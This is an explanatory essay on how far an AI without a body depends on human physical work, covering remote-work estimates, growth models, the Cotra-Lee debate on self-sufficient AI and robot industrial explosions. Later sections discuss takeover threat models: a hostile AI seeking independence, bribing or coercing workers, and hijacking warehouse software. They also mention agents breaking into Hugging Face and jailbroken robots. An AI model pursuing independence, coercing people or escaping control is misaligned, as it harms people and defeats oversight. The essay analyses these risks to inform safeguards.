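Far more people drive, build, cook, clean, nurse patients or repair things than run laboratory experiments, and an AI without a body can't do any of this work directly. If physical work were a small share of the economy, an AI that could only think and send messages might still take over most paid work. The AI also depends on physical work to keep running, since its computers need electricity and repairs.

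### Jobs that people can do from home

During the first COVID lockdowns, Dingel and Neiman estimated how many American jobs people could do from home (*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, 2020). They used government surveys that ask workers in nearly a thousand occupations what their jobs involve. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day or said that operating vehicles or machinery was very important to their work. Then they counted the workers in the remaining occupations.

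"How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?" (2020) estimated that 37 per cent of US jobs, which paid 46 per cent of all wages, could be done entirely from home. The share was 83 per cent in education and 76 per cent in finance, but only 19 per cent in construction and 4 per cent in hotels and restaurants. It was lower in poorer countries, at under 25 per cent in Mexico and Turkey.

Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because they excluded only jobs with an obvious obstacle to remote work. They counted 98 per cent of teachers as able to work from home, and counting them as unable to would lower the total by about six percentage points. When they rated each occupation by their own judgement instead, they got 32 per cent.

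These are shares of jobs, and most jobs mix several kinds of work. An architect draws at a desk but also visits the building site. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* therefore looked at individual tasks, using GPT-4o to label every task in the same government database. About 34 per cent of tasks could be done remotely, but only 13 per cent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. An AI that could do every remote task would still leave important work for people in most occupations.

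The two results differ partly because people accepted lower standards during the pandemic. A teacher can give lessons from home for a few months, but someone still has to supervise the children in person.

AI also cannot yet do all the work that can be done remotely. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed more than half of its projects. For now, then, 34 or 37 per cent is closer to a limit on what AI could do without a body than a measure of what it does.

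### When only remote work speeds up

Suppose AI makes remote work ten times as productive while physical work stays as it is. The effect on output depends on how easily firms can replace one with the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and remote work becomes 10 per cent cheaper compared with physical work, firms will use about 5 per cent more of it for each hour of physical work. If the elasticity is 1, they will use about 10 per cent more.

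Let R be the amount of remote work and N the amount of physical work, both equal to 1 today, and take remote work to be 37 per cent of inputs. With an elasticity of 1, the usual formula is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Output = R^0.37 × N^0.63

When R rises to 10 and N stays at 1, output is 10^0.37, or about 2.3 times what it was.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the two kinds of work complement each other, and the formula becomes:

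Output = 1 / (0.37/R + 0.63/N)

When R rises to 10, the bottom of the fraction falls from 1 to 0.037 + 0.63, or 0.667, so output rises only 1.5-fold. If remote work became infinitely productive, the first term would vanish and output would be 1/0.63, or about 1.6 times today's. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, with physical work taking the place of slow experiments. A restaurant chain with unlimited planning could improve its menus and rotas, but its cooks could still make only so many meals.

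Strictly, the formulas should use each kind of work's share of costs rather than of jobs, so the 46 per cent of wages is probably a better figure. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) count 62.4 per cent of American employees in 2025 as having cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. That category includes nurses and shop assistants, who mostly have to work in person, so it overstates how much an AI without a body could do. The table repeats the calculation for each share, with remote work ten times as productive.

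| Measure | Share | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Ceiling, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (Epoch AI) | 34% | 2.2 × | 1.4 × | 1.5 × |
| Jobs (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% | 2.3 × | 1.5 × | 1.6 × |
| Wages (Dingel and Neiman) | 46% | 2.9 × | 1.7 × | 1.9 × |
| Cognitive occupations (Korinek and colleagues) | 62% | 4.2 × | 2.3 × | 2.7 × |

Economists disagree about the elasticity. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, though they note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI thinks the elasticity is well above 1, partly because American output fell by only about 9 per cent in early 2020, even though roughly a third of workers had switched to working from home. It also cites studies of how easily firms substitute skilled for unskilled workers. Those estimates are mostly between 1 and 3, but the figure may be around 4 after correcting for unpublished results.

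The pandemic is poor evidence for a high elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work. Accountants did the same work from home, while lorry drivers and farm workers kept travelling to their jobs. This showed that accounting can be done remotely, but the elasticity depends on whether more accounting can replace driving. Epoch AI accepts that the figures might only show that a lot of work could always have been done remotely, but argues that automating it would still have a large effect. The studies of skill have a similar problem, since some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to be physically present. The elasticity is probably low at first and higher over decades, as firms redesign what they sell. Banks, for example, eventually replaced many of their branches with websites.

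Even with an elasticity of 0.5, Epoch AI expects the American economy to about double if AI takes over remote work. This is above the table's ceiling of 1.5 because Epoch AI also assumes that half of the displaced workers move into physical jobs. Much of the growth therefore comes from people doing more physical work. With an elasticity of 10, which Epoch AI considers closer to the truth, the economy would grow more than tenfold.

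Korinek and colleagues modelled the years to 2030 and left out rapid progress in robots. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, output is 32 per cent higher, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower, and wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher. We would expect this if physical work became the scarce input. The scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the Anthropic Institute, which published them, belongs to a company that sells AI.

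Growth could also be much slower. Jones and Tonetti modelled an economy that gradually automates more of its tasks, while the remaining tasks act as "weak links" that limit total output. In their model, the faster growth makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been.

### What keeps an AI running

Firms can sometimes operate with less physical work, but computers always need electricity. Cotra, a researcher at METR who studies whether AI could take over the world, has proposed a milestone based on this dependence. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. Such a population would need chips, power plants, factories, and robots to maintain them.

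Electricity is the most urgent need. A data centre usually has backup generators, but their fuel often lasts only a day or two. The power stations that normally supply it need fuel deliveries and operators, and the power lines need crews to repair them after storms. Solar panels can run unattended for much longer, but they need batteries to keep a computer on at night, and somebody has to replace the electronics that connect them to the grid.

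Cooling is nearly as urgent. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and servers shut down within minutes if the cooling stops. Software can control the pumps and fans, but at present a technician has to replace any that break.

Chips themselves wear out much more slowly. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Software handled nearly all of them with little help from staff. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions. If each of those faults had permanently ruined a chip, about 6 per cent of the chips would have failed per year, and at that rate half would still work after 11 years. Old chips probably fail faster than new ones, so this estimate may be too optimistic, but an AI with power and cooling could last for years on the chips it already had.

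Making new chips takes far more people. Miners dig up very pure quartz, refineries and furnaces turn silicon into thin wafers, and factories use lithography machines to print circuits on them. The factories also need special gases, spare parts and engineers who know the quirks of each machine. The ships, lorries and aircraft that connect these sites need crews and mechanics too.

Nobody seems to have counted the people in the supply chain that sustains AI. In a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guessed that today's AIs need tens of millions, and said she would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes. It is hard to say where the chain ends. A chip engineer needs food, so a farmer arguably helps to maintain AI too, though robots replacing the engineer would need electricity and spare parts instead of food.

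### Cotra and Lee on when AI could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in January 2026 that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

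They differ partly over what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their hands are also far behind human ones, and worries even more about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals from cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week to replace a worn-out elbow motor may not be worth having, however clever it is.

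Lee's pessimism comes from watching other robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, probably because of repairs, human support and thin profits. Lee expects that going from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable humanoids will take another 10 to 20 years.

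Software seems to be the main obstacle for ordinary chores, as Cotra says, but we can't infer much from that about how often robots will need replacement parts. If sales of humanoids doubled every year from roughly 20,000 in 2025, they would reach about 20 million a year in 2035. That would bring the total to tens of millions of robots just in time for her date, provided they were good enough. But Cotra doesn't rely entirely on humanoids. Specialised machines could do much of the work, and she thinks a very capable AI might skip conventional robots by inventing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

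Lee's other main argument is that chipmaking relies on knowledge nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because chips are in short supply and automating their production would be profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. GPT-5 improved its protein recipes in much this way. But each of its reactions took about a day, whereas an advanced chip spends around three months in the factory, so an AI learning to make chips from scratch would discover some of its mistakes much later.

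The two also disagree about how many people would still be needed. Cotra thinks it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a large AI population with only thousands of humans. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while a person does the rest, and points out that these people can't all live in one place, since someone who frees a jammed machine at a mine in Chile has to be in Chile.

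This is a good reason to expect companies to keep employing people, since hiring someone for the last 1 per cent is usually cheaper than building a robot for it. It gives less support to the idea that an AI could never manage without them. A company stops automating when the next step no longer saves money, but an AI whose goal was independence might accept a much higher cost.

It might also accept much worse results. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could produce anything at all in an industry without people. No major industry has reached it. If people stopped doing farm work, the tractors would sit idle and there would be no harvest. Adequacy is far below what Cotra calls "supremacy", the point at which removing people would increase output, as it does in chess.

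An AI could be self-sufficient with robots that no sensible company would buy. Even a robot that lasts a month could be good enough if it helped to build more than one replacement in that time, after allowing for the power, parts and chips it used. Lee's worry about elbows is therefore a serious objection, but its strength depends on how fast robots break and how fast other robots can repair or replace them.

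Lee says he would change his mind if cheap, easily repaired humanoids began spreading quickly. Cotra would push her dates later if general-purpose robots stopped improving, which has not happened so far. Even Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots can replace people, by using people as what Trenton Bricken calls "meat robots", though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

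### Robots that build robots

Once robots can build and maintain other robots without people, the number of robots can grow exponentially. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. In the third, tiny machines made with nanotechnology could double in number in days or weeks.

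The first stage is hard to reconcile with the earlier arithmetic. If physical work stays as productive as it is now and complements remote work, unlimited thinking raises output by a factor of only 1.6. For output to rise tenfold, AI would also have to make builders and drivers several times more productive. Better instructions and scheduling would help, but the clerk who works for the agent Luna does not seem to be several times more productive.

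Biology gives some support to the last stage. A comment on *The industrial explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. But neither fruit flies nor the ribosomes Kurzweil pointed to show that anyone could build a tiny machine that makes computers.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to go more slowly than improvements in AI software. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. AI programs double in efficiency every year or less, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Building a factory also takes longer than copying a program. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also start from the fact that robots, unlike software, have to be manufactured.

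The second stage has had the most careful treatment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and asks how fast an economy without human labour could grow. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity aluminium smelters buy. He replaces the workers with robots and computers, puts as much output as possible into building more capacity, and calculates the fastest rate at which everything can grow together. In his model, output doubles in about a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time.

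That is so much faster than today mainly because we consume about four-fifths of what we produce. Building twice as many factories is of little use if nobody is available to work in them. An economy that can build its workers can reinvest far more, and Binder estimates that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

Growth would start more slowly because there are few robots now and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in two. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows firms to change their production methods, and its central estimate is four to eight months for each doubling, which is more optimistic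 than the one-year estimate.

Other economists support the general conclusion, though the speed is more doubtful. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, because machines could make more machines.

Some objections concern resources. Binder accepts that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would stretch the doubling time to nearly two years. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argues that four hours of battery storage is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable. More storage would cost more and slow growth further, but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

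Another objection is that robots may be unable to do some tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one. This works only if those people have the right skills and live where the work is.

Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If the robot worked at a quarter of human speed for half the day, it would take 48 weeks to do so. The robot would still be a good investment if it lasted for years, but a terrible one if it broke down after a month.

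The biggest uncertainty is Binder's starting assumption that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Binder argues this because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require a good grasp of space and movement. That may be true of an AI that can do all of them. But current models prove theorems while doing badly at perspective, so success at most remote work doesn't mean that AI will soon be able to operate robots. Binder's tables can show how fast an automated economy might grow once it exists, but not when it will start.

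### Keeping AI away from robots

If AI still depends on people for physical work, we could try to keep it that way. In the comments under an earlier essay in Understanding AI, Lee argued that avoiding putting AI in charge of weapons and important infrastructure would be more useful than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. He doubted Karnofsky's claim that AIs could build up enough military equipment to defeat everyone. He said that even with a trillion dollars, they would need permits for large factories, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and some of the workers would report what they were building.

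One reader went further and suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another preferred requiring repair robots to have an operator on site, who might control up to ten of them. The first reader replied that a ban on dexterity would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can see what a robot's hands can do but can't easily tell whether it has a secret internet connection.

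Neither rule would do much to prevent harm done through software. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used no robots. An AI could also still use people to do physical work. Another reader pointed out that workers in a large warehouse already pack whatever appears in the software's orders, so an AI that took over the software could send goods wherever it liked.

A lack of robots might do more to limit how long a hostile AI could last. Cotra argues that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed every human, or they would soon lose their power supply. But this dependence on humans protects us only from an AI that is trying to survive and understands what it needs. It would not stop an AI that helped a terrorist make a virus or caused a disaster by mistake. Cotra also thinks AIs might take over while people were still doing essential physical work, by forcing or persuading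 them to continue.

The number of people an AI needs therefore matters a great deal. An AI would find it very hard to control tens of millions of workers who wanted to stop it. If it needed only a few thousand, it might be able to bribe or threaten enough of them, or find some who were on its side.

Even tens of millions of workers might have less power over an AI than we would expect from their number. Most of the mines, power lines and lorries that keep AI running also keep people alive, so we could not shut them all down to stop an AI without putting our own lives at risk. It would make more sense to cut the power to its data centres, if we knew which ones it was using. Stopping the supply of new chips would also hurt people less, but the existing chips might keep working for years.

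Robots would bring their own dangers, whether or not an AI was hostile. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people bypassed the safety training of robots that run on language models. The same tricks that get a chatbot to write something dangerous could get a robot to run into someone or set off explosives. A robot can also hurt people by accident, for example by leaving a full glass on a sloping table. A robot that moves around a home can record much more than a fixed camera, which would help a government watch its opponents.

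Perlo and colleagues also worry that robots would concentrate power, because employers who own them depend less on workers. Binder applies the same reasoning to governments. Rulers have usually needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A government with an automated economy and army might not need its citizens for either, much as some rulers with oil wells can already ignore their people. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would also produce four times as much, including weapons, as a similar rival.

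These seem to be stronger reasons to restrict capable robots than the fear that a chatbot will build itself a body. But restrictions would give up large benefits, because robots could look after old people and do farm and factory work as the number of workers falls. Binder doubts a ban would last, since any state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that did not.

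The rule about on-site operators might be a reasonable compromise. It would allow most of the useful work, and with ten robots to an operator, 20 million robots would need two million operators spread over many places, far more than an AI could easily bribe. But if the operator's approval is only a step in the software, an update could remove it, so the robots would have to be built to be unable to move without someone there.
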